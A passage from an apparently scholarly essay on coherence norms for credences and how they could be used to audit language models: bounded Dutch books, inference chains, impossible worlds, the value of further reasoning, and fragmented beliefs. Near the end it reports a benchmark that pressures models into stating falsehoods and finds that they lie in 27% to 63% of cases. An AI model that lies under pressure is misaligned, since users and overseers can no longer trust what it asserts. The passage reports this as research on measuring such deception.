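- For a fixed k, the time needed to check Incₖ grows only polynomially with the number of claims, but checking whether the credences are fully coherent is NP-complete.

The first part takes De Bona and Finger's result about exploitability and distance and applies it to each small set separately. The second part holds because a bettor who moves up a level can still make all the smaller bets.

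The host with two dinner guests illustrates the increase. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that Ana will come, 0.7 that Ben will come and 0.7 that they will not both come. Any two of these credences are coherent, so betting on only two guarantees the bettor no gain. A one-unit bet on each of the three loses her at least 0.1, as it did at a threshold of 0.7. If the bettor instead spreads a single unit of stake equally over the three, the guaranteed gain is 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

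The third part matters because an audit may include many questions. A hundred claims form 161,700 sets of three, each with at most eight combinations of truth values, which a computer can check quickly. But the hundred claims together may have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Coherent credences in N claims are a weighted average of at most N + 1 worlds, so anyone who has found suitable worlds can easily prove that the credences are coherent. Finding those worlds is harder. For example, if a model is certain of each of many formulas, its credences are coherent only if some world makes all the formulas true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time unless P = NP.

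Limiting the number of claims does not by itself excuse ignorance of logic. If W contains only logically possible worlds, Peirce's Law and its denial have only one possible combination of truth values. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would then give a level-2 bettor a profit of 0.3 per unit staked. To excuse the student, the auditor has to let the bettor use only the rule about denials, that exactly one of the two claims is true. She then passes because her credences add up to 1. Dragonevskiy doesn't need this restriction for questions about mountains and capital cities, because logic alone doesn't settle the answers.

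The number of claims is also only a rough guide to how hard a clash is to find. The staffing rules include only eight claims, but finding the clash among them takes a long search. Now suppose a model gives each of 1,000 lottery tickets a 0.002 chance of being the only winner. The mistake is easy to find, because the chances add up to 2 when they should add up to no more than 1. Yet any 500 of these credences add up to exactly 1 and are coherent, so a bettor needs at least 501 of them to guarantee a profit.

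### Doubt along a chain of ten steps

Long arguments need separate treatment, because small doubts about many premises can add up to serious doubt about a conclusion. An agent's doubt about a claim is 1 minus its credence in that claim. If premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only in worlds where at least one premise is false. The total weight of those worlds is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, so coherent doubt about the conclusion can't exceed that sum.

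Dragonevskiy extends this result, which the philosopher Ernest Adams developed, to agents who are slightly incoherent. Suppose each step of an argument uses the previous claim and at most m further premises, each with a credence of at least 1 − ε. Suppose also that the agent's doubt may exceed the coherent limit by up to δ at each step. After n steps from p₀ to pₙ,

1 − c(pₙ) ≤ (1 − c(p₀)) + n(mε + δ).

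Take the chain of ten conditionals again, with a credence of 0.98 in p₀ and 0.99 in each conditional. Here m is 1 and ε is 0.01, so each step can add 0.01 of doubt, plus δ:

| Steps taken | Lowest credence allowed if δ = 0 | Lowest credence allowed if δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

For comparison, if the eleven premises were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.886.

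Dragonevskiy also concludes that a bettor can profit from a model that is too confident at the end of a chain. The inequality doesn't support this, because it sets a minimum for the credence in p₁₀ but no maximum. Since p₁₀ may be true for reasons unrelated to the chain, even a credence of 1 is coherent with the other numbers. A maximum would require another connection, such as certainty that p₁₀ is true only if p₀ is, which would limit the credence in p₁₀ to 0.98. Without such a connection, this test can't detect a model's complete confidence in a conclusion it reached through ten uncertain steps.

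The test does detect when the model doubts p₁₀ too much. Suppose its credence in p₁₀ is only 0.5. A bettor sells the model one bet on each of the eleven premises for a total of 10.88 and buys a bet on p₁₀ from it for 0.50, so the model pays a net 10.38. If all the premises are true, the model collects 11 and pays out 1. If any premise is false, it collects at most 10. Either way it loses at least 0.38, or about 0.032 per unit staked.

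That book needs all twelve claims. If the auditor asks about nothing else, a bettor who can combine only eleven cannot guarantee a profit. But if the auditor also asks about p₁ to p₉, the model's credence must fall by a total of 0.48 over ten steps, so it falls by at least 0.048 in at least one step, where the conditional allows only 0.01. A level-3 bettor can bet on that step alone and gain at least 0.038/3, or about 0.013, per unit staked. An auditor can therefore bring a distant clash within reach by asking about the steps in between, though an auditor who dismissed any profit below 0.02 as noise could still miss it.

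When the premises are uncertain, even full coherence constrains credence in the conclusion less as the chain grows. With the same doubts, the lowest credence it permits reaches 0 after 98 steps. But if the model is certain of every premise, coherence requires it to be certain of the conclusion too, however long the chain. A limit on the length of inferences therefore matters most in logic and mathematics, where people usually treat the premises as certain.

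### Short inferences and finished ones

A fixed limit doesn't depend on the agent's history, so two auditors who use the same rules and limit will reach the same verdict on the same answers. Under Pettigrew's standard of personal possibility, the auditors would also have to know what the model had ruled out.

Suppose two models are certain of p₀ and of all ten conditionals, but each has a credence of 0.5 in p₁₀. The first model has already worked through all ten steps, ruled out the worlds in which p₁₀ is false, and then ignored the result. The second has never tried. A test that covers inferences of up to five steps excuses both, while the personal standard faults the first. If we ask about p₁ instead, which follows in one step, the two standards disagree about the second model:

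| Claim with a credence of 0.5 | Has the model drawn the inference? | Five-step limit | Personal possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁₀ | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| p₁₀ | No | Passes | Passes |
| p₁ | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| p₁ | No | Fails | Passes |

Both standards give awkward results. The fixed limit excuses a model that has a proof and disregards it (first row), and the personal standard excuses Kelly's mistake (last row). An auditor could fault a model that fails either standard, but would then have to find out what the model had worked out, which using the fixed limit by itself avoids.

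The auditor also has to decide what counts as one step. Peirce's Law is one step away if the rules include "fill in the truth table", and several steps away if they allow only small moves such as modus ponens. Skipper and Bjerring leave the choice of rules open so that their model can fit different kinds of reasoner. For a language model that can run programs, the length of a written proof may be a poor measure of reach. An auditor who relied on it would excuse the model for missing the clash between the eight staffing rules, even if the model could have found it with a single call to a scheduling program.

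## Whether a standard relative to the agent forbids anything

Under Pettigrew's standard, a model that misses the conflict between the eight staffing rules is excused as long as it has not ruled out the world in which the hospital follows them all. Critics worry that no agent could fail this test, because it could answer every charge of incoherence by pointing to another world it has not ruled out.

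### A norm that nobody can break

Dogramaci raises this worry in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* about Williams's version of the norm, which ties an agent's credences to whatever might be true by her own lights. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.5 that it will snow, and 0.75 that it will do one or the other. If she thinks it can't do both, the last credence should be 1. But we can also describe her as giving credence 0.25 to its doing both. Her credences then fit together, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Dogramaci thinks this more charitable description is always the correct one, since it only requires crediting her with one more possibility. Likewise, a student who accepts every premise of a proof and still doubts the conclusion can reply that, for him, the conclusion might be false.

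This is mathematically possible because any credences pass when every combination of truth values is open, as with the three claims A, B and C. An observer who infers the worlds from an agent's credences can therefore always find enough worlds for those credences to pass.

Dogramaci reports Williams's suggestion that an agent might accept a particular logic, which would limit her possibilities regardless of what she said about them. Someone who accepted classical logic would then be mistaken if she said that it might be both raining and not raining. But every possibility left to her would obey classical logic, so she would have to be at least as confident of Fermat's Last Theorem as of the axioms that entail it. The norm therefore either forbids nothing or requires logical omniscience again.

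Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. Even if there may be nothing that everybody must be certain of, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. Pettigrew has often proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), where ¬ means "not", while teaching logic. He has therefore ruled out every world in which that formula is false, so he must be certain of it. He could still break the norm, because the reasoning that rules out those worlds normally makes him certain of the formula but might sometimes leave him with a credence of 0.5.

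This answers the charge that the norm is empty, but the forecast of rain and snow raises the further problem of how to tell that an agent has ruled out a world when her credences suggest otherwise. Pettigrew's example points to a solution, because his years of proofs are evidence, independent of his present credence, of what he has ruled out. Where such evidence exists, the norm does forbid something. If an auditor has only the credences a model states, Dogramaci is right that a more charitable description will always be available.

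### Norms for reasoning

Dogramaci's own proposal combines Hacking's idea with advice from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. An agent need not believe a claim if she has no interest in it and no reason to take one. But if she is interested in it, or ought to be, she must believe it when she recognises that it follows from what she knows, or when it follows by a simple step. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger from the bear, so she is at fault for missing one step. Most people have no such reason to care about Fermat's Last Theorem.

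The proposal concerns what an agent is in a position to know, because if it concerned only what she actually knows, she could escape every requirement by refusing to believe things. Suppose a detective has considered whether the butler or the maid committed a murder, and can know that exactly one of them did. Her credences in the two claims should then add up to 1. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, she must revise them on the basis of her knowledge that exactly one of the two is guilty. If she reached a total of 1 through some unrelated muddle, her reasoning would still be faulty, even though her credences would be fine.

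These norms do forbid some things. But every proof consists of simple steps, so a duty to take each simple step would amount to a duty to be omniscient. Dogramaci avoids this because nobody need be interested in all the claims along the way. In an audit, the auditor decides which claims come up. Suppose a model knows p₀ and the ten conditionals leading to p₁₀. If the auditor asks only about p₁₀, the model need not believe it unless it recognises that it follows. But if the auditor asks about p₁, p₂ and so on in turn, each answer puts the next claim one simple step away, and the model has to believe each claim up to p₁₀. Asking about the intermediate steps therefore makes the test harder, as it does for bettors who can combine only a few claims.

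### Noticing what one has ruled out

The "revenge" objection is that an agent might not notice when a claim has become true in every world she has left open. Pettigrew answers that this "cannot happen without you realising it", but that already looked doubtful in the staffing rules example.

The answer also fits badly with Pettigrew's reply to Dogramaci, which depends on the possibility of an agent who has ruled out every world where a claim is false but isn't certain of the claim. If realising that the claim holds in every world she hasn't ruled out means being certain of it, no such agent can exist, and nobody can break the norm. If realising it means something less than being certain, Pettigrew needs to explain what it does mean.

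He could perhaps keep both replies by separating them in time. Suppose the student finishes the truth table for Peirce's Law on Monday and sees that the law is true in every row, but by Friday her credence has slipped back to 0.7. She realised the law was true when she ruled out the last world, so she now breaks the norm. Blaming a person for forgetting seems harsh, but a language model may not have that excuse, because its derivation can still be in the text it is working from when it gives a contrary answer. On this reading, the norm covers only conclusions that an agent has drawn at some point, so a model that has all the pieces of a proof but never puts them together will pass.

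### Letting in the impossible

Other critics object to the impossible worlds themselves. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how little the worlds exclude if we admit all of them. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 that tomorrow will be cold and wet, 0.5 that it will be wet, and 0.1 that it will be wet or windy. These numbers are the wrong way round, because each claim entails the next. Yet the following weights reproduce them:

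| Claims true in the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Cold and wet", "wet", "wet or windy" | 0.1 |
| "Cold and wet", "wet" | 0.4 |
| "Cold and wet" | 0.3 |
| None of them | 0.2 |

The same recipe works for any finite list of credences, so Elliott doubts that the weights tell us anything that the list doesn't.

He also finds a problem in standard probability theory, which requires that if a set of worlds has a probability, so does its complement, and that if two sets do, so does their overlap. The set of worlds where "it will rain" is not true must then have a probability, but no sentence is true in exactly those worlds. "It will not rain" isn't, because both sentences are true in some impossible worlds and neither is true in others. The agent therefore has credences in contents that no sentence expresses, and there are at least as many of these as of ordinary contents. To prevent this, we would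 have to remove worlds until "not" and "and" behaved classically, and the agent would then have to be certain of every logical truth that uses only those two words. These include Peirce's Law if we rewrite each "if X then Y" as "not both X and not Y".

This argument doesn't apply to Pettigrew, because he doesn't require a claim for every set of worlds. Elliott warns that dropping this requirement causes a problem, since theorists use the extra sets to derive numerical credences from a person's choices or comparisons. The problem matters less in an audit that takes the numbers directly from a model's answers. The objection that the weights don't constrain credences holds only for an agent who has ruled out nothing. Once the forecaster sees that "cold and wet" entails "wet", she has to drop the world with weight 0.3, and her credences of 0.8 and 0.5 no longer meet the standard.

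Removing only the blatantly impossible worlds does not easily solve the problem, as the chain of ten conditionals showed. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, Bjerring (2010) illustrates the difference between blatant and subtle impossibilities with bets. He would not stake his laptop against a penny on Fermat's Last Theorem, since he can't prove it himself, but he would accept any bet that paid a penny if his bicycle was not red and blue all over. The philosopher David Lewis also wanted to separate subtle impossibilities from blatant ones, but admitted that he didn't understand how.

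There may be no way to forbid obvious contradictions without demanding logical omniscience. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that if every world settles every sentence of the language, each impossible world contains a contradiction that a single step of reasoning can expose. A world is logically possible if it gives every negation and every conditional the truth value that its parts dictate, so an impossible world must get at least one of these wrong, and one step is enough to show the error.

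Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, shows how this works. Suppose the student keeps open a world in which the law is false. By the rule for arrows, (p → q) → p is then true and p is false. The world also has to settle p → q:

- If p → q is true, then modus ponens applied to (p → q) → p gives p, which is false in this world.
- If p → q is false, then its "if" part, which is p, must be true. But p is false in this world.

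Either way, the world contains a blatant fault. If we remove all such worlds, the student has none left in which the law is false, so she must be certain of the law before she draws the table.

The proof depends on worlds that assign a truth value to every sentence, but Pettigrew's worlds need to do so only for the claims on the agent's list. If Peirce's Law is the only claim on the student's list, she can keep a world in which it is false, because that world contains no other claim to conflict with it. If her list also includes p, p → q and (p → q) → p, Bjerring's argument applies and she must be certain of the law. An auditor can therefore rule out blatant faults among the claims that have come up without demanding omniscience. As with Dogramaci's norms, the test gets stricter when the auditor asks about the intermediate steps.

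The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that anyone who falls short of omniscience must miss some trivial consequence of what they believe. He adds that it is never determinate which one they have missed, so nobody can properly accuse them of a particular oversight. Bjerring and Skipper reject this proposal in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, and prefer to judge competence by what an agent can infer when asked, as they do when they count inference steps. Jago's proposal would also be of little use in an audit, which is meant to find particular faults.

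### Too many meanings of "world"

In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani thinks that the choice of which worlds to count as possible undermines both the Dutch book and the accuracy arguments for coherence. A "guaranteed" loss could mean a loss in every world that could have been real. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, so they are the same man in every such world where he exists. On this reading, anyone less than certain that they were the same man faces a guaranteed loss. A guaranteed loss could also mean a loss in every world that is possible for all the agent knows, or a loss whatever the non-logical words in the sentences mean, even if "author" meant "surgeon".

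A sure loss could also mean a loss in every world where the agent has her actual credences. A bettor who knew only those credences could guarantee a profit from such a loss. On this reading, anyone who is not certain of her own credences is incoherent. Suppose a model has credence 0.5 in a claim, but only credence 0.8 that its credence in the claim is 0.5. It will sell for 0.8 a bet that pays 1 if its credence in the claim is 0.5. In every world where the model has its actual credences, it must pay out 1, so it loses 0.2.

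If an agent is irrational whenever she fails on at least one reading, then nearly everybody is irrational, since one possible reading counts only the actual world, but if she has to fail on every reading, nobody is. We could define a separate sense of "irrational" for each reading, but Mahtani thinks the word would then mean very little. The remaining option is to choose one reading, and she argues that we can do this only by checking which one classifies as irrational the agents we already consider irrational. Anyone who disagrees about those agents can reject the choice, so the theorems can't justify any principle of rationality.

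Pettigrew justifies his choice on the grounds that a rational agent does as well as she can from her own limited point of view. But he supports this idea partly by appealing to our judgments about cases, so Mahtani could make the same complaint about it. Her argument is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to prove from betting losses alone that an agent is irrational.

An auditor doesn't need to settle what "irrational" means, but does have to state which worlds the test counted. If a hospital manager will use the model's answers, the relevant losses are those in every logically possible world. If a developer wants to know whether the model ignored its own conclusions, losses in the worlds the model has left open are more informative.

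### When an agent ought to think harder

Even if Pettigrew's norm forbids some things, it seems to reward laziness. A student who never draws a truth table never rules anything out, so the norm can permit her credence of 0.7 in Peirce's Law indefinitely. Pettigrew, again following Hacking, answers with a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that compares acting now with gathering information first.

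Let λ_w be the agent's weight on world w, let u(a, w) be the value of option a in that world, and let b be the option that looks best to her now. If she does some reasoning first, she will learn which of the sets E₁, …, E_k contains the actual world. Let aᵢ be the option that will look best once she has learned that it is Eᵢ. Then

Σ_w λ_w·u(b, w) ≤ Σᵢ Σ_{w in Eᵢ} λ_w·u(aᵢ, w).

Among the worlds in Eᵢ, no option, including b, has a higher weighted total than aᵢ. Summing over all the sets proves the inequality. The difference between the two sides is what she can expect to gain from the reasoning, and she ought to do it whenever that gain outweighs the time and effort it takes.

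Suppose she must answer a yes-or-no question in logic. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and her credence in "yes" is 0.6. If she answers "yes" now, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she works out the truth first, she will answer correctly and get 1. She should therefore work it out if that costs less than 0.8. With other credences the limit changes:

| Credence in "yes" | Expected value of answering now | Most she should pay to work it out |
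|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Inconclusive reasoning can also be worth something, provided it might change her answer. Suppose a quick check gives the right result 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If she starts from a credence of 0.6 and follows the check, her expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a gain of 0.4. A check that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because she would still answer "yes" after a negative result.

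The theorem also has a version for accuracy. With a credence of 0.6, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.24, and working out the answer reduces it to 0. To say that she ought to work it out, we have to decide how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

Pettigrew finds this approach attractive partly because it needs no line between blatant and subtle contradictions. Someone who doubts that "not (A or B)" entails "not A" is at fault because a moment's thought would settle it. A logic teacher can be at fault for doubting a law that a new student may reasonably doubt, because the teacher can prove it with much less effort.

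However, the approach excuses more than it first appears to. An agent's credences may fit many different sets of weights, and Pettigrew says that she must do the reasoning only if it is worth the effort on all of them. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, has to answer a question about B, and can work out whether A is true. If she puts half her weight on the world where both are true and half on the world where neither is, settling A also settles B and is worth 1. If she spreads her weight equally over all four combinations, settling A tells her nothing about B. Her credences fit both sets of weights, so she has no duty to look into A, however easy that would be. She can't use this excuse if she can work out B directly, since every set of weights that fits her credences gives B a total of 0.5.

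Overconfidence is a more serious loophole. An agent with credence 0.99 in "yes" expects to gain only 0.02 by checking, so she can skip checking whenever the effort outweighs that gain, even if the answer is "no". Pettigrew's norm allows her to have that credence before she has ruled anything out. An auditor who knows that a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.99 would expect a gain of 0.8 from checking. It therefore seems better to base the duty to think on the model's track record than on its confidence.

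The theorem still implies that an agent who can reason without time or effort ought to be logically omniscient. Such an agent ought to settle every logical question on which it is uncertain, because doing so would improve its expected accuracy and take no time or effort. It need not know every empirical fact, since observation may still take both. Pettigrew thus reaches Smithies's asymmetry between logic and other subjects by a different argument. This needn't conflict with Dogramaci's view that being ideally rational doesn't include being able to calculate without limit, since the conclusion applies only to agents who already have that ability.

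A language model that can reason further by using more computation lies between the student and this costless agent, and the price of computation determines where. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 that the hospital can keep all eight staffing rules. A night without a doctor would cost £10,000, and a standby doctor costs £500. If the model has to advise the manager now, it should recommend the standby, because going without one has an expected cost of £1,000. If it first runs a search that settles the question, the hospital will need the standby only if the rules clash, which reduces the expected cost to £50. The search is therefore worth up to £450. If it costs £5, the model can be faulted for not running it, but if it costs £2,000, the model should recommend the standby and leave the question open.

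The verdict on the same answers can therefore change when computation gets cheaper, or when someone relies on them for a more important decision. If a developer or user limits the model to a quick reply, the model may have done as well as it could within that limit, and whoever set the limit is responsible for the search it didn't do.

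## Whether a model's answers form one set of beliefs

Every coherence test assumes that the answers come from a single believer. If one forecaster has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and another has credence 0.6 that it will not, a bettor can profit by betting with both, whatever the weather. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, because they are two people who disagree, but one forecaster who gave both numbers would be incoherent. With a person, there is rarely any doubt that the answers come from one believer. But a language model learns from the writing of people who disagree, talks to many users at once and can play whatever character a user asks for, so its answers may not come from a single believer.

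### Whether coherence norms apply to a language model

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses "arational" for things to which the norms of rationality don't apply. A toaster, for example, has no consistent opinions, but that doesn't make it irrational. The paper gives two reasons for thinking that a language model might also be arational.

One reason to doubt that a model's internal states are beliefs is that beliefs aim at truth. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant does nothing wrong if they aren't one. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict how text continues. It may form a picture of the world because this improves its predictions, but a simpler and less accurate picture would be just as good if it predicted equally well. On this argument, states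 learned this way aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world.

The other reason a model's answers may not form one set of beliefs is that its training text is full of contradictions. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their opinions should not contradict each other, but pre-training rewards a model for reproducing the contradictions in its text.

Hofweber and colleagues accept both arguments for models that have had only pre-training. Developers usually train a model further, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to earn higher ratings. If the ratings reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's internal states can acquire truth as an aim and so become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs then work against that aim, and Joyce's accuracy argument applies to the model's credences as it does to a person's. Raters can reward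 only what they take to be true, however. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but point out that philosophers have a similar worry about human perception, which may show people only how things appear.

### Reading a credence from "yes" and "no"

To apply the accuracy argument, we need to know what a model's credences are. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probabilities of the possible replies. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

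cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model asked about p gives probability 0.42 to assent, 0.18 to dissent and 0.40 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in p is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. If it gives 0.30 each to assent and dissent when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5. The two credences add to 1.2, so the model's exploitability is 0.1. The definition of credence deliberately allows sums other than 1, because if it set the credence in not-p to 1 − cr(p), no model could fail on a claim and its denial.

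The formula doesn't account for how often a model avoids the question. If a model assented with probability 0.007, dissented with probability 0.003 and otherwise declined to answer, its credence would also be 0.7. An auditor who wants to excuse ignorance should therefore report the share of evasive replies as well.

Even when coherence norms apply, contradictory answers are hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to be coherent or may simply have reproduced contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training a new model on text with a controlled amount of contradiction. They report that in related work the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training text, and they take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect. But a model that only imitated its text would do the same, so the result doesn't show which explanation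 is right.

### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that conflicting authors can make a model's credences conflict even if the model predicts their text perfectly. Suppose two authors have each written 500 notes about an old bridge. The first always writes that it is safe, and the second always writes that it is not. The first usually writes formally and the second casually:

| Style | Notes calling the bridge safe | Notes calling it unsafe | Share calling it safe |
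|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 350 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Casual | 150 | 350 | 0.3 |

A model that has learned these frequencies gives "the bridge is safe" a credence of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked casually. A bettor can sell the model a bet on the bridge's safety for 0.7 using formal language, then buy it back for 0.3 using casual language. The payouts cancel, so the bettor gains 0.4 whether or not the bridge is safe.

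In general, let ρ be the correlation between style and author, which is 0 if style is unrelated to the author and 1 if it identifies the author. Each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The two authors are equally common, and so are the two styles, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the first author wrote a formal note is also (1 + ρ)/2. For a casual note it is (1 − ρ)/2. The bettor's guaranteed profit is the difference between these two probabilities, ρ. The bettor stakes 1 on each of two bets, so the profit per unit staked is ρ/2, or 0.2 in the example. This is also the distance from the credences of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, the nearest credence that is the same in both styles.

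The model's credences are coherent within each style of question. When asked formally, for example, it gives 0.7 to "safe" and 0.3 to "unsafe". But if we ask formally whether the bridge is safe and casually whether it is unsafe, the model gives both claims a credence of 0.7. If we set the threshold for belief at 0.6, the model then seems to believe both a claim and its denial.

Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't help. Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and this penalty is strictly proper. After a formal question, the model's expected penalty is about 0.611 if it gives "safe" a probability of 0.7, and 0.693 if it gives 0.5. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would be coherent but worse at prediction. The penalty for each answer doesn't depend on whether it agrees with the answer in the other style.

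A natural objection is that the model has correctly predicted what each note's author would write, since a formal style is evidence about who is writing. On this view, the two numbers are predictions about different notes, so they don't conflict.

Dragonevskiy agrees that the model has made no error as a predictor of text. But the user of a deployed model chooses how to word a question, and the wording doesn't affect whether the bridge is safe. An engineer who asks formally and a walker who asks casually want to know the same thing but get opposite advice. On this view, the fault is a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need.

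This is a good reply when the two questions ask the same thing, but the auditor has to check that they do. If a user asks whether football players may handle the ball, American spelling is evidence that the user means American football. The theorem also applies only to a model that does nothing but predict text. Further training could reward a model for giving the same answer in both styles, although Dragonevskiy still found differences between question formats in models trained to follow instructions.

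### Information available for some purposes only

People's answers also depend on how someone asks the question. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people trying to think of a six-letter English word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other would say "yes" at once if asked whether "dreamt" is a word ending in MT. She can use what she knows to answer that question but not to solve the puzzle.

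Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an "access table", which lists the conditions in which she may have to choose and gives a separate coherent credence function for each. In each condition, she should choose the option with the highest expected value according to that condition's credences.

This also lets us require logical competence without requiring omniscience. A single credence function that respects every obvious step must respect the whole chain, as with the ten conditionals. A fragmented agent can respect each step in the condition where she is attending to it, even if no single one of her credence functions respects them all.

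Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence amounts to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both", so it can't be true. Watson doesn't see this at first, and the bet looks good to him if his credence in the sentence is above 0.05. He then considers the parts of the sentence one by one. In Elga and Rayo's model, what he learns from each part becomes available in every condition, until he sees the contradiction and declines the bet. A language model differs because what it works out in one session is not normally available in another.

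The two-author model looks fragmented, with one coherent set of credences for formal questions and another for casual ones. But if we can give every question its own condition, we can describe any contradictory answers as fragmented, and Dogramaci's worry about overly charitable descriptions returns. Elga and Rayo therefore require conditions broad enough to describe the agent's behaviour systematically, which rules out a separate condition for every prompt. Two styles that each cover thousands of questions could meet this requirement.

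They also deny that a high credence in one condition is enough for belief. Otherwise the person stuck on the puzzle would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling and that it isn't. Requiring a high credence in every condition would be too strict, because she would then not believe that "dreamt" is such a word. They would ascribe beliefs to someone when those beliefs predict roughly the same behaviour as the access table does. By this standard, the two-author model has no overall belief about whether the bridge is safe, because neither "it is safe" nor "it is unsafe" would predict its answers in both styles.

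### Contradictory answers from separate sessions

Suppose two users ask a model in separate sessions whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it tells one "yes" and the other "no". Whether anyone has contradicted themselves depends on what we count as the believer. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", each tied to the memory of one conversation. On this view, the two quasi-agents disagree with each other, as two forecasters might, and neither has contradicted itself.

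Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, that the best candidate for the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation. Each time a model produces a word, it draws on stored results of its earlier processing as well as on the text. With 100 earlier tokens, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 connections to that earlier processing. They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a model together with a persona, such as the helpful assistant, in which case two sessions with the same assistant might belong to one believer. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the opposite extreme, Jonathan Birch's view that the character has no lasting mind even within a single conversation, partly because several models may take turns producing its words.

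Another test is how well we can predict a model's answers by treating it as a single believer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three subjects: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, many of which required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet.

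This is good evidence that answers to different prompts can reflect something shared. It doesn't show that the answers are coherent, since credences in a claim and its denial could both depend on the same underlying number and still add up to 1.2.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. If the probabilities a model states for one case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, two answers based on separate reasoning would differ by 0.11 on average, and two based on the same reasoning by 0.08. A bettor who saw both answers before choosing which way to bet would profit from even these random differences.

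One pair of contradictory answers therefore tells us little. An auditor could instead ask the same question ten times in each of two styles, using a fresh session each time:

| "Yes" to formal questions | "Yes" to casual questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A settled answer with occasional slips |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Fragmentation, if other questions divide in the same way |
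| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Uncertainty, or no belief |

In the last case, an uncertain model should state a probability near 0.5 and give cautious advice. If it is confident every time but gives opposite answers, it seems to have no belief on the question. Incoherence is clearest when a model asserts both answers in one session, with the first still in its context.

Too much incoherence in a model's answers would suggest that it has no beliefs to test. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists coherence among the conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, along with appearing across different subjects and guiding the system's output. If that is right, a coherence test can find faulty beliefs only in a model that is mostly coherent.

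### What an assertion shows about belief

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd when someone asserts it, although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 12 models tested recognised the oddity. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet.

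But the models' judgments about what a speaker could say in a situation didn't match their judgments about which situations a speaker might be in. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. A model can therefore have learned that assertions express belief without its own assertions doing so. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) goes further and argues that models lack the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Even if that is right, users read the words in the ordinary way and act on them, and sentences read that way can contradict each other.

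Research on lying needs a way to separate what a model asserts from what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, and also asked about the same fact neutrally. The researchers repeated the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief and counted a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If the answers disagreed, the model was recorded as having "no belief" and so, under this definition, could not lie. Among ten well-known models available in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% to 63%.

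If an auditor put the pressured and neutral answers into one coherence test, a lying model would seem to believe both a claim and its denial, even though a person can lie about the poverty rate without being confused about it. For a related reason, Hofweber and colleagues exclude models that can lie from their account. Their formula calculates a model's beliefs directly from its answers.

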